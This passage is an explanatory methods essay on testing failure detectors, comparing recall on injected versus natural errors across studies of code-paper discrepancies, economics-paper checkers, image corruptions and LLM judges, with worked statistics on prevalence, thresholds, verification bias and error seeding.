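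| Detector | Injected errors | Natural errors, ward 1 | Natural errors, ward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 55% | 60% |
| B | 93% | 50% | 66% |
| C | 91% | 45% | 70% |
| D | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| E | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| F | 10% | 2% | 5% |

In ward 1, the ranking is the same as on the injected errors, but detector A misses 45% of failures instead of 5%. In ward 2, the correlation with the injected scores is 0.99, where 1 means that the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, but the best three detectors are in reverse order. The correlation is high because A, B and C are much better than D, E and F on both tests. The hospital would never buy D, E or F, so the correlation is little help in choosing among A, B and C.

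The third claim is about changing one detector. If developers train detector D on more shortened alarms, its recall on injected errors might rise from 50% to 80% because it has learned to recognise the cut, while its recall in the wards stays the same. Comparing six unchanged detectors can't show whether this has happened. In one real example, Penquitt and colleagues' label checker lost most of its lead over an older method when tested on natural errors.

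### Code that does not match its paper

*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) has the largest comparison of detectors on both natural and injected errors. It tested 22 language models on finding places where a research paper's published code does something different from what the paper describes. The 92 natural discrepancies came from complaints on GitHub and from reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce the work. For the 543 injected ones, GPT-5 edited the code of 204 papers, usually changing a few lines in a single file.

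Each model received a paper and its code and listed the discrepancies it found. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, then checked whether the list included the known discrepancy. Across all 22 models, the correlation between recall on injected and natural discrepancies was 0.94. Baumgärtner and Gurevych conclude that the injected set is reliable for comparing models, but that testers should measure absolute performance on the natural set. The table shows the eight best models.

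| Model | Recall, injected | Recall, natural |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 64.3% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.4% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 48.6% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.4% | 39.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 44.0% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.4% | 34.8% |

Scores on injected errors do not carry over to natural errors. The drop ranges from 3 to 29 percentage points, so no fixed adjustment would correct them. GPT-5 led GPT-OSS 120B by 26 points on the injected discrepancies, but each found 38 of the 92 natural ones.

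The ranking is also much less certain among the eight best models, where the correlation is only 0.47, compared with 0.94 overall. The overall correlation mostly reflects the gap between strong and weak models, because the other 14 all had a recall below 28% on the injected set and below 24% on the natural one.

Part of the disagreement at the top of the rankings is probably because GPT-5 wrote the injected discrepancies. Without the three GPT-5 models, the correlation among the remaining five is 0.86, although five models is a very small sample. Across the full set, the correlation rises from 0.94 to 0.98 when the whole GPT-5 family is excluded. Testers comparing models should therefore avoid errors written by one of those models or a close relative. GPT-OSS 20B may have had a different advantage, since it also judged which answers matched.

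The difference between 46.7% and 41.3% could also be due to chance, since it is five discrepancies out of 92 and each figure has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. The natural set is large enough to show that GPT-5's recall is far below 70%, but too small to show which of the top few models is best.

The mix of error types explains little of GPT-5's drop. The hardest discrepancies to find were important steps in the code that the paper never mentions. These made up 32% of the natural set and 12% of the injected one. Reweighting GPT-5's recall on each type to match the natural mix lowers its overall recall only from about 66% to 63%. Most of the 29-point drop must therefore come from differences within each type, such as how hard the discrepancies were to notice or how familiar GPT-5 was with its own edits.

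The study also offers some evidence on whether improvements on injected errors carry over to natural ones. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave the best models the code without the paper, recall fell by an average of 19.2 points on natural discrepancies and 16.3 on injected ones, so supplying the paper helps by a similar amount on both. Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat the older Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8.0 points on the injected set and 7.6 on the natural one. But moving from GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5 raised recall by 5.7 points on the injected set and lowered it by 5.4 on the natural set, a decline that a team using only the injected set would have missed.

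### Three models at a time

Comparisons of only a few systems are harder to interpret. In *DataTrace*, three models ranked in the same order on 10 real data-pipeline incidents as on injected faults of entirely different types. A second comparison used newer models and 40 real incidents from 10 databases. The models had to name the faulty part of the pipeline.

| Model | Correct, injected faults | Correct, real incidents |
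|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% (38 of 39) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% (2 of 40) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% (0 of 40) |

The order held again, but DeepSeek ranks above Gemini on the real incidents because of only two cases. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29 points higher on the real incidents, while DeepSeek scored 36 points lower. Based on DeepSeek's 41%, we would have expected it to solve about 17 of the 40 incidents.

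GPT-5.6 Sol is so much stronger than the other two models that almost any reasonable test would rank it first, so the matching order is weak evidence that injected faults could separate models of similar ability. The order of the three models from the first comparison did change on a separate set of 43 cases, most of them built on real company pipelines. GPT-5 Mini solved four cases, GPT-5 three and GPT-4o Mini two, so the top two swapped places on a difference of one case.

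In all these tests, the model is told that something has gone wrong and asked for the cause, so the tests can't measure whether it would have noticed the problem unprompted or how often it would raise a false alarm.

### Corrupted images and real bad weather

Computer vision researchers have compared artificial and natural difficulties across many more systems. Their studies test a model's robustness, meaning how well it does its job in poor conditions, rather than whether a detector can spot its failures. But they still show what a correlation between artificial and natural tests can mean.

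Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied models that divide a street photograph into regions such as road, car and pedestrian. All had trained on Cityscapes. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, and then on ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog.

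Models' average scores on the corrupted photographs correlated with their scores on ACDC at 0.759. The researchers take this as support for using artificial corruptions to compare models. The same group's broader benchmark of 76 models of this type, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), reaches the same conclusion.

Individual corruptions varied widely around the average. Artificial snow had a correlation of 0.867 with real snow, even though the two look different to a person. Artificial fog had a correlation of only 0.349 with real fog, and altered brightness only 0.270 with real night-time photographs. Artificial frost, made by laying a semi-transparent picture of frost over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. Testers therefore can't assume that the edit named after a natural problem is the best substitute for it.

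An earlier, larger study seems to have found the opposite. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models that name the main object in a photograph, many of which were specially trained to be more robust. They found that robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones.

Taori and colleagues measured something different from a model's total score. They argued that a model may do well on an unusual set of photographs simply because it is more accurate on all photographs. To remove this effect, they calculated

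ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test, acc₂ its accuracy on the unusual photographs, and β the accuracy on those photographs that is typical of ordinary models with the same acc₁. They call ρ the effective robustness. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the unusual one, and another scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary models with those standard scores typically reach 70% and 80% on the unusual test, the first model has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −4, although the second has the higher score on both tests.

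One of the natural tests was ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition. Among models without special robustness training, accuracy on the old photographs predicted accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly. Among the remaining models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to mislead a model.

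Both studies can be right, because they measured different things. Agnihotri and colleagues compared total scores. A model that is good at labelling the parts of street photographs will tend to do well in both artificial and real snow, so some of the 0.759 probably reflects general ability. Taori and colleagues measured what remained after accounting for that ability. The natural tests also differed. ACDC contains the kinds of weather that some of the artificial corruptions imitate, while ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs, so there was less reason to expect results on corrupted images to predict performance on it.

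Someone choosing a model to use can go by its total score without knowing why the model is good. The distinction matters for the third claim. Taori and colleagues found that a few artificial changes, such as altered brightness and blur, predicted robustness to new photographs better than others did. But models trained on brightened or blurred images did not become much more robust to those photographs.

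Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks to prepare it for them, had a more mixed effect. The team tested it on short video sequences, scoring each model by its worst answer among nearly identical frames. The trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they lost less accuracy than expected. However, one widely used type of model was 8.5 points less accurate on these sequences with the training than without it. One success was a method that trains on heavily altered images, which had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

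The same problem affects comparisons of detectors. The correlation of 0.94 among the 22 models that checked code is between total scores, so it may mostly show that better language models are better at both tasks. To find out whether a change to a detector helps, developers need to test the detector before and after the change, on both kinds of error and at the same false-alarm rate.

### A benchmark near its ceiling

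Injected errors also become less useful for ranking once the best detectors catch nearly all of them. This has happened quickly with detectors that check economics papers. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, needed an automatic way to check 1,000 papers they had generated with AI, each evaluating a policy such as a tax or subsidy. They created a list of error types called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and built a benchmark of policy papers with inserted errors.

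About eighteen months before the September 2026 report, the first reasoning models caught around 30% of the inserted errors. By February 2026 the best models caught about five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The lowest cost of achieving 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year. This is real progress on a fixed task. Today's best models can recognise nearly all the inserted errors when each paper contains only one.

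A benchmark can no longer separate the best detectors once they all score near 100%. On a test with 200 errors, a recall of 99% means two misses and 98% means four, a difference that could easily be chance. Two detectors could both score 99% and still differ greatly on natural errors, and an upgrade that halved the natural errors missed might not change the benchmark score.

The newer model's 99% recall also has no matching precision figure. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. The newer model's precision may be different.

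Natural errors may also come in groups. The 99% applies to papers with one error, and recall fell when a paper contained several. Baumgärtner and Gurevych combined the known discrepancies in 20 papers with others that three models had found and people had confirmed, for a total of 129, or about six per paper. Not all of these would count as errors in an economics paper, but they suggest that a document with only one error is an unusually simple case.

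The list of error types is another limit, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim that CRED covers every checkable error. If it left out 30% of natural errors, recall on all natural errors could be as low as 69%, and lower still if the natural errors it does cover were harder to detect than the inserted ones.

The method of inserting errors can affect the score as much as the subject does. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert errors that undermine a paper's main claims, producing 713 paper-error pairs. According to Baumgärtner and Gurevych, the models tested on them missed most of these errors. Some of the contrast with CRED comes from newer models, but neither score could substitute for the other, even though both are tests of "finding errors in research papers".

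Results on natural errors in published research have been much lower, though none are for the model that reached 99%. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) uses 91 errors in 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them with a precision of 6.1%. Early reasoning models had a recall of around 30% on CRED, which is not much higher, so the inserted errors may not have been far easier to find. But the papers came from different fields, and nobody has published later scores on these natural errors to show whether recall rose as fast.

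A smaller and more recent test gives some reason for caution. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), Toda asked several models to check four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. ChatGPT Pro did best and sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Four papers are too few to estimate recall, and finding a flaw in a proof differs from checking a policy evaluation. The test also took place in June, a month before Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% on CRED.

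When the best detectors score too close to the maximum to be ranked, benchmark builders can insert subtler errors or put several in each paper. This would let the benchmark rank those detectors on inserted errors again. To learn whether the ranking also holds for natural errors, the builders would need to run the same detectors on a set of natural errors large enough to show differences in performance.

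## Alarm thresholds, clean records and the rarity of failures

A hospital that has chosen a detector must still set a threshold, the minimum score at which the detector flags a recording. Testers can use injected errors to measure how recall changes with the threshold. The number of false alarms depends on the good records and on how rare failures are, and a balanced test set can mislead testers about both.

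### Why testers balance the set

Balancing the test set gives a much tighter estimate of recall from the same number of recordings, because the uncertainty depends on the number of failures tested, *n*. The standard error of a recall *R* is √(R(1 − R) ÷ n), so with 300 failures and a recall of 0.90, the 95% interval is about 3.4 percentage points either way. If the hospital's 600 test recordings contained failures at a natural rate of 1%, there would be only six, and one extra miss would lower recall by 17 points.

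Measuring the false-alarm rate may take more good recordings than a balanced set provides. With 300 good recordings, a measured rate of 5% could mean a true rate from about 2.5% to 7.5%. If 1% of recordings in use are failures, precision could then be anywhere from 27% down to 11%. Good recordings need no editing, so testers can often add thousands more. To show with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 good recordings with none flagged.

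### From recall to precision

The precision formula given under premise 5 comes from counting flags. Out of N records, the detector flags RπN failures and F(1 − π)N good records. Precision is the first number divided by their sum. N cancels, which leaves πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)F).

The table applies this to a detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05.

| Share of records that are failures | Precision | F1 |
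|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Equivalently, the odds that a flag is correct are (R ÷ F) × π ÷ (1 − π). If 1% of records are failures, recall must be at least 99 times the false-alarm rate for at least half the flags to be correct. A detector with a recall of 0.90 would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% or less.

F1 changes with the prevalence of failures because it includes precision. Calibration, the match between a detector's stated probabilities and how often failures occur, also changes. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not, because recall uses only the failures and the false-alarm rate uses only the clean records. They can still change if the records themselves change, for example if a faulty sensor makes failures both more common and harder to recognise.

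### Adding the cost of mistakes

The best threshold depends on prevalence and on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The average cost per record is

π(1 − R) × cost of a miss + (1 − π)F × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the hospital has three possible thresholds. The last three columns give the total cost per 10,000 recordings, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | 50% failures, miss costs 1 | 1% failures, miss costs 10 | 1% failures, miss costs 100 |
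|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 20% | 1,150 | 2,010 | 2,280 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | **750** | 595 | **1,495** |
| High | 70% | 0.5% | 1,525 | **350** | 3,050 |

Testers who pick the threshold with the best accuracy on a balanced set will choose the middle one, because accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally. In use, that method is right only if a miss is (1 − π) ÷ π times as bad as a false alarm, which is 99 times at a prevalence of 1%. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, the high threshold is better.

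Staff may find it hard to quantify the harm of a missed alarm, but they can weigh the extra failures caught against the extra false alarms. At 1% prevalence, moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 20 more failures per 10,000 recordings and adds about 445 false alarms. The move is worthwhile if the hospital would accept about 22 more false alarms for each additional failure caught.

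If the detector gives accurate probabilities, testers can calculate the alarm threshold. When a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag any recording with more than a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being a failure. But if its probabilities are accurate for a set in which half the recordings are failures, the equivalent threshold is 91% when only 1% of recordings are failures.

### When the good records are too tidy

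Adjusting for prevalence can't correct a false-alarm rate that testers measured on unrepresentative good records. Suppose the hospital's detector flags 5% of good recordings with a clean signal and 40% of good recordings with a noisy signal. If 30% of good recordings on the wards are noisy, the overall false-alarm rate is 15.5%. Testers who used only clean recordings to measure the false-alarm rate would predict a precision of 15% at 1% prevalence, but the actual precision would be below 6%.

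If the test includes recordings with and without noise, testers can weight the false-alarm rate for each kind by its share of recordings on the wards. They can't estimate the rate for noisy recordings if the test has none. Similarly, false alarms rose on real clinical notes because the good notes in the injected test were unusually complete.

Clean parent records can cause this problem even if nobody has tidied them, because recordings in which the monitor worked properly may be easier to read than average. Testers should therefore also measure the false-alarm rate on the random sample of untouched records.

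### Twenty-one evaluators for school software

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors whose flags were mostly false alarms. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students, uses language models to check responses for problems such as unsafe advice, factual errors and missing content. Over six months, 2.5 million checks produced 140,000 flags, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. Some of the unconfirmed flags may still have marked real failures that the second model missed.

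The team first tried random production records, but these contained too few failures to be useful. It then built two synthetic sets. The team used the first, 2,482 difficult requests with ordinary answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, to measure how often the evaluators raised flags. The second had 570 responses with obvious failures, which the team either prompted a model to produce or wrote by hand.

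Rohlfs and colleagues then chose a judge model for each of the 21 evaluators and rewrote the instructions to tell the judges to ignore debatable or minor problems. They also had most of the judges check each response several times, flagging it only if it failed every check.

| On the 2,482 ordinary answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures among the flags | 24 | 43 |
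| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The team audited the first set of flags partly with fixed rules and the second entirely by hand, so the two precisions are not strictly comparable. It also chose the final settings using the same 2,482 answers, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones. Precision would also be lower where failures are rarer, falling from 49% to about 9% if they were a tenth as common and nothing else changed. Ordinary production requests may partly offset this drop by causing fewer false alarms than these difficult ones.

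Before the changes, the weakest evaluator caught 73% of its obvious failures; afterwards, every evaluator caught all of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team used these cases to choose the settings and required a perfect score from the four most safety-critical evaluators. The smallest group had only 12 cases, so a perfect score there is compatible with a true recall of 74%. The set also contained no borderline failures, which evaluators with more lenient instructions are most likely to miss.

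For three of the safety-critical evaluators, requiring three failed checks instead of one reduced flags by only about 40%. If the judge's false alarms were independent, this change would cut a 5% false-alarm rate to about 0.01%. The judge must therefore often have repeated the same mistake. Rohlfs and colleagues think the new instructions accounted for most of the overall improvement.

### Detectors that reproduce their training error rate

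A detector's training data can also make it flag too much or too little. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested detectors that mark unsupported words in text written by language models. It combined 6,461 human-annotated examples from six datasets, covering tasks such as summarisation, translation and question answering.

One detector was trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of training examples contain semi-natural errors. Another was trained on RAGTruth, where most summaries contain few or no errors. The table compares their F1 scores with that of GPT-5-mini, which was given only instructions.

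| Test data | Words marked as errors | PsiloQA detector | RAGTruth detector | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth summaries | 3% | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| RAGTruth answers | 4% | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Mu-SHROOM answers | 33% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Summaries by older systems | 47% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

The PsiloQA detector marked too many words where errors were rare, and the RAGTruth detector marked too few where they were common. F1 tends to fall as errors become rarer, but that can't explain the whole pattern, since GPT-5-mini did about as well where errors were rare as where they were common. The RAGTruth detector also had an advantage on the first two rows because it had trained on similar text from the same collection.

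Huang and Lane conclude that balancing the classes is not enough. They recommend including enough examples of rare error types and either preserving the error rate expected in use or explicitly accounting for it. The datasets also differ in their tasks and annotation rules, so the study can't show how much of the problem a better training error rate would fix.

### Choosing a detector without labels

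Developers who have no labelled failures sometimes inject errors into their own data and choose the detector that finds them best. Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection*, tested this with 19 candidate models and ten datasets, which included recordings of heartbeats, air temperatures and server activity. They injected nine types of anomaly, including added noise and changes in scale or speed.

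For four of these types, choosing the model that scored best on injected anomalies was significantly better than random choice on five to eight of the ten datasets, and never significantly worse. Choosing by labels on a fifth of the data was never significantly better than using any of these four types. However, the best available model significantly outperformed the chosen one on six to eight datasets.

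These results may be somewhat optimistic. Goswami and colleagues used labels to find which types of injection worked best, although the same types did well across their datasets. Some of the test anomalies were also artificial, and 100 of the 250 recordings in their main collection contained added noise or distortion. This may have favoured models that did well on injected noise.

Injection did much worse in a larger comparison, *Retrieval Over Training* (Panourgias, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026), which tested ways of choosing among 32 detectors on 251 recordings. A perfect detector would score 1. Injection averaged only 0.40, though it was the best of the methods that choose a single detector without labels. Combining the scores of all 32 detectors, also without labels, reached 0.64. The best earlier method that learns from labelled recordings reached 0.69, and the paper's new method,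 which looks up which detectors did well on similar labelled recordings, reached 0.74. These two methods fell to 0.50 and 0.59 when they had no labelled examples from the same field.

The 0.40 may understate what injection can do, because the version that Panourgias and colleagues cite injects anomalies into a simulated recording instead of the original. It builds the simulation from the original's repeating pattern and random noise (Liu, Lee and Paparrizos, 2025, *TSB-AutoAD*), which may lose features that matter for choosing a detector. But automatic selection is difficult in general. Liu and colleagues tested 70 variants of many kinds, and over half were not significantly better than a random choice.

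*RAMSeS* (2026) criticises injection-based selection for assuming that synthetic anomalies resemble real ones. Experiments on images show that this assumption matters. In *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023) blended pairs of normal images into synthetic anomalies and used these anomalies to choose among ten models.

| Task | Best model chosen using synthetic anomalies | Best model chosen by always taking the largest |
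|---|---|---|
| Spot a bird of another species | 109 of 200 | 32 of 200 |
| Spot a flower of another species | 62 of 102 | 49 of 102 |
| Spot a defective product, first dataset | 2 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Spot a defective product, second dataset | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

A blend of two bird images can differ from both birds much as another species would. Blending whole images doesn't reproduce a bent pin on a circuit board well, because the bent pin is a small local change. Even for birds the practical gain was small, with an average AUROC of 0.988 for the chosen models and 0.982 for the largest.

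Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection Under Data Scarcity*, had more success on the first of those product datasets. They used an image editor to add defects at four levels of severity and restored the rest of each photograph. They then used these defects to choose a detector for each product, and measured how far its AUROC fell below that of the best detector available. The average shortfall was 0.016 with only the mildest defects, and 0.024 or 0.025 with any one of the other three levels. Using the same detector for every product gave a shortfall of 0.029, even though the team had used real defects to find the best one.

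Mild defects are probably more useful because most detectors catch the severe ones. Defect quality also matters. In a smaller comparison, the shortfall was 0.027 with an older method that makes cruder defects and 0.010 with the team's own method. But detectors chosen in this way were slightly worse than the fixed choice at outlining defects, so testers should compare detectors on the task they will perform.

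Pröll and colleagues then applied the method to a hydroelectric turbine for which they had 190 photographs and no real defects. The detectors separated synthetic defects from good images with an AUROC of 0.980. On edited images with no defect, a form of sham edit, the AUROC was 0.583, close to the 0.5 expected if the detectors did not respond to the editing itself. This suggests the detectors were mostly responding to the defects, but the team can't check its choice of detector until the turbine develops real defects.

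### Setting the threshold on ordinary records

Anyone who has chosen a good detector must still set its alarm threshold. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, and Goswami and colleagues scored each model at its best threshold and treated choosing the threshold as a separate problem.

The hospital can set a threshold without labels by deciding how many flags its staff can review. If they can review 1,000 of every 100,000 recordings, testers run the detector on a sample of ordinary, unedited recordings and set the threshold so that it flags the highest-scoring 1%. The workload will be about right as long as future recordings resemble the sample. The testers can then run the detector on the injected errors at the same threshold to estimate recall. A threshold chosen on injected errors alone would give the hospital the recall it wanted on those errors but no control over the workload.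 None of the selection studies tested a threshold set on ordinary records, so how well such a threshold works on natural failures is unknown.

Unnoticed failures in the sample don't affect the workload, but they mislead testers who assume that every recording is good and treat the 1% flag rate as the false-alarm rate. Suppose 0.5% of the recordings are failures and the detector flags 90% of them. Then 450 of every 1,000 flags are correct, and the true false-alarm rate is about 0.55%. The threshold is stricter than the testers intended, so the detector misses some failures it would have caught at a true false-alarm rate of 1%.

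The effect is worse when failures outnumber the flags. If 2% of the recordings are failures, even a perfect detector can flag only 1,000 of the 2,000 failures. In general, recall can't exceed the share of recordings flagged divided by the share that are failures. Staff can reduce the effect by reviewing the flagged recordings and removing confirmed failures from the sample before the testers set the threshold again.

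The hospital shouldn't reset the threshold every day to keep the number of flags constant. If a software fault made failures twice as common, the number of flags would stay the same and nobody would be alerted. With a fixed threshold, the number would probably rise, though a change in the detector can also cause a rise. At MagicSchool, the pass rate on factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day because a vendor had upgraded the judge model. Rerunning the detector on a stored set of good and edited recordings would show whether the detector had changed.

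## Checking the test set against a few natural failures

Testers can run the detector on any natural failures they have found, using the same threshold as for the injected errors, and compare its recall on the two sets. A few dozen natural failures are enough to reveal a large gap. However, every method of finding natural failures favours some kinds over others, and the comparison can be badly misleading if testers used the detector to help choose them.

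### Where to look for natural failures

Complaints and incident logs over-represent conspicuous failures, so recall measured on them may be too high. But if the hospital already uses the detector and staff correct whatever it flags, few of the failures it flags will lead to a complaint. The log will then consist mostly of failures the detector missed, and recall measured on it will be far too low.

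Expert review of flagged records finds the most failures per hour of reading, but testers can't use these failures to measure the same detector's recall, because the result would be 100% by definition. Failures that another detector flagged are better, but both detectors may tend to catch the same failures.

Reviewing unflagged records chosen purely at random reveals failures the detector missed. Reviewers find few failures per hour this way, and they may overlook subtle ones.

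Running the system under conditions that provoke failures can produce many semi-natural failures quickly, but how hard they are to detect depends on those conditions. If engineers add noise to the patient's trace until the monitor fails, the same noise may also lower the detector's recall below what it would be on the wards.

Medical researchers have studied what happens when a test's result affects who gets a definitive diagnosis. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, calls this partial verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagine 500 people having a cancer scan and some of them then having a biopsy.

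| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Scaling each group up to its full size gives 67 cancers caught out of 117, a recall of 57%. The false-alarm rate falls from 42% to 9%.

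This correction assumes that the people biopsied in each group were typical of that group. If doctors chose the 40 people with normal scans because they had symptoms, cancer was probably more common among them than among the other 360, which would make 57% too low. Testers who combine failures from several sources should therefore record how they found each one. Only records that they selected at random, at known rates, allow a reliable correction.

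### How much 20 failures can show

Suppose testers find 20 natural failures without using the detector, and the detector then flags all 20. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the recall R at which a detector would catch all 20 only 2.5% of the time:

R²⁰ = 0.025, so R = 0.83

The interval runs from 83% to 100%, as it did for Lin and colleagues' 20 false peer reviews. A perfect score on 20 failures is therefore consistent with a recall of either 85% or 99%.

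Twenty failures are more useful for detecting a large drop in recall. If the detector's recall on natural failures were 90%, it would catch 15 or fewer of the 20 only about 4% of the time, so testers could take such a result as a warning that the injected errors were too easy. They would get this warning about 76% of the time if the true recall were 70%, but only 37% of the time if it were 80%.

These calculations treat the failures as independent. If 12 of the 20 came from one patient with a faint heartbeat, they would provide much less information than 12 failures from different patients. Testers should reweight the injected recall to match the mix of failures among the 20 before comparing it with the recall on those 20.

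### Estimating recall in use

To estimate recall on the wards, testers need to know how many failures the detector missed. Suppose the hospital runs the detector on 10,000 ordinary recordings, and it flags 300. Staff review all 300 and confirm 60 failures. They then review a random 500 of the 9,700 unflagged recordings and find 2 failures.

Estimated failures missed = 9,700 × 2 ÷ 500 ≈ 39

Estimated recall = 60 ÷ (60 + 39) ≈ 0.61

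The exact 95% interval for 2 failures in 500 recordings is 0.05% to 1.44%. Across all 9,700 recordings, that is between 5 and 139 missed failures, so recall could be from about 0.30 to 0.93. If staff had found one failure instead of two, the recall estimate would have been 0.76, and with three it would have been 0.51. Reading 2,000 unflagged recordings and finding 8 failures would narrow the interval for recall to about 0.44 to 0.78.

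If staff had found no failures in the 500, the estimate would have been 1.00, although the interval would have extended down to 0.46. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected recall of 100% because the researchers had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that this gives people who evaluate their own search systems a perverse incentive to read fewer unselected documents, because they are then less likely to find one that the system missed.

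Webber also gives a method for when people can review only a sample of the flagged records. Testers use the samples from the flagged and unflagged groups to calculate the probability of each possible number of failures in each group. They then randomly draw a number of failures for each group according to these probabilities, calculate recall, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. In Webber's simulations, this method was more accurate than the usual formula, which assumes that errors in the estimate are symmetrical.

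Testers can make better use of their reading time by sampling more heavily where failures are likely, such as among recordings that scored just below the threshold. They must weight each failure by the number of recordings it represents. If they read 250 of the 700 recordings near the threshold and 250 of the other 9,000, each failure in the first group counts as 2.8 failures and each one in the second counts as 36. They still need to sample the second group because it may contain the failures the detector is least able to recognise.

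Teams may prefer to report the share of unflagged records that are failures, because the figure is usually small. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) shows that this adds nothing to recall once the prevalence π and the share of records sent for review, *b*, are known:

share of unflagged records that are failures = π(1 − R) ÷ (1 − b)

In the hospital's sample, 99.6% of unflagged recordings are good, and the detector misses 39% of failures. These are two descriptions of the same result, because the missed failures are the other 0.4% of unflagged recordings.

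### Estimating the remaining errors from seeded ones

Error seeding uses recall on injected errors to estimate how many natural errors remain. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, attributes the idea to H. D. Mills. If a program's tester, who doesn't know where the injected errors are, finds the same share of both kinds,

estimated natural errors = natural errors found × injected errors ÷ injected errors found

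Suppose the tester finds 80 of 100 injected errors and 12 natural ones. The estimated total is 12 × 100 ÷ 80 = 15 natural errors, so 3 remain. But if natural errors are half as likely to be found as injected ones, the tester has caught 40% of them. The total is then 30, so 18 remain instead of 3.

Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to calculate confidence limits for Mills's estimate. The limits allow for chance, but they can't correct for natural errors being harder to find than injected ones.

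*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested this assumption on 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions, each with one seeded error, and measured how long each version ran on average before it failed. Both seeded and natural errors ranged from easy to extremely hard to find. The paper presents this as support for treating the two kinds as about equally difficult, but two groups can cover the same range and have very different averages. Errors of the same type also varied in difficulty, and a seeded error occasionally corrected a natural one.

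The hospital can check the assumption with its random sample. If the detector's recall on natural failures were 90%, as it was on the injected errors, there would be 67 failures in total, including the 60 confirmed and 7 missed. A random 500 of the 9,700 unflagged recordings would then contain two or more failures only about 5% of the time. Finding two suggests that natural failures are harder to detect than injected errors, but the hospital would need to read more recordings to be confident.

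### Comparing two detectors

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of errors without injecting any. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) recounts how the mathematician George Pólya applied the same reasoning to two proofreaders. If one finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is *ab* ÷ *c*.

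People first review the flags from two AI detectors to confirm which are failures. Suppose detector A found 60 failures, detector B found 50, and both found 40 of the same ones. Detector A caught 40 of B's 50 failures, or 80%. If B's failures are typical of all failures, A's recall is 80% and the total number of failures is 60 ÷ 0.80 = 75.

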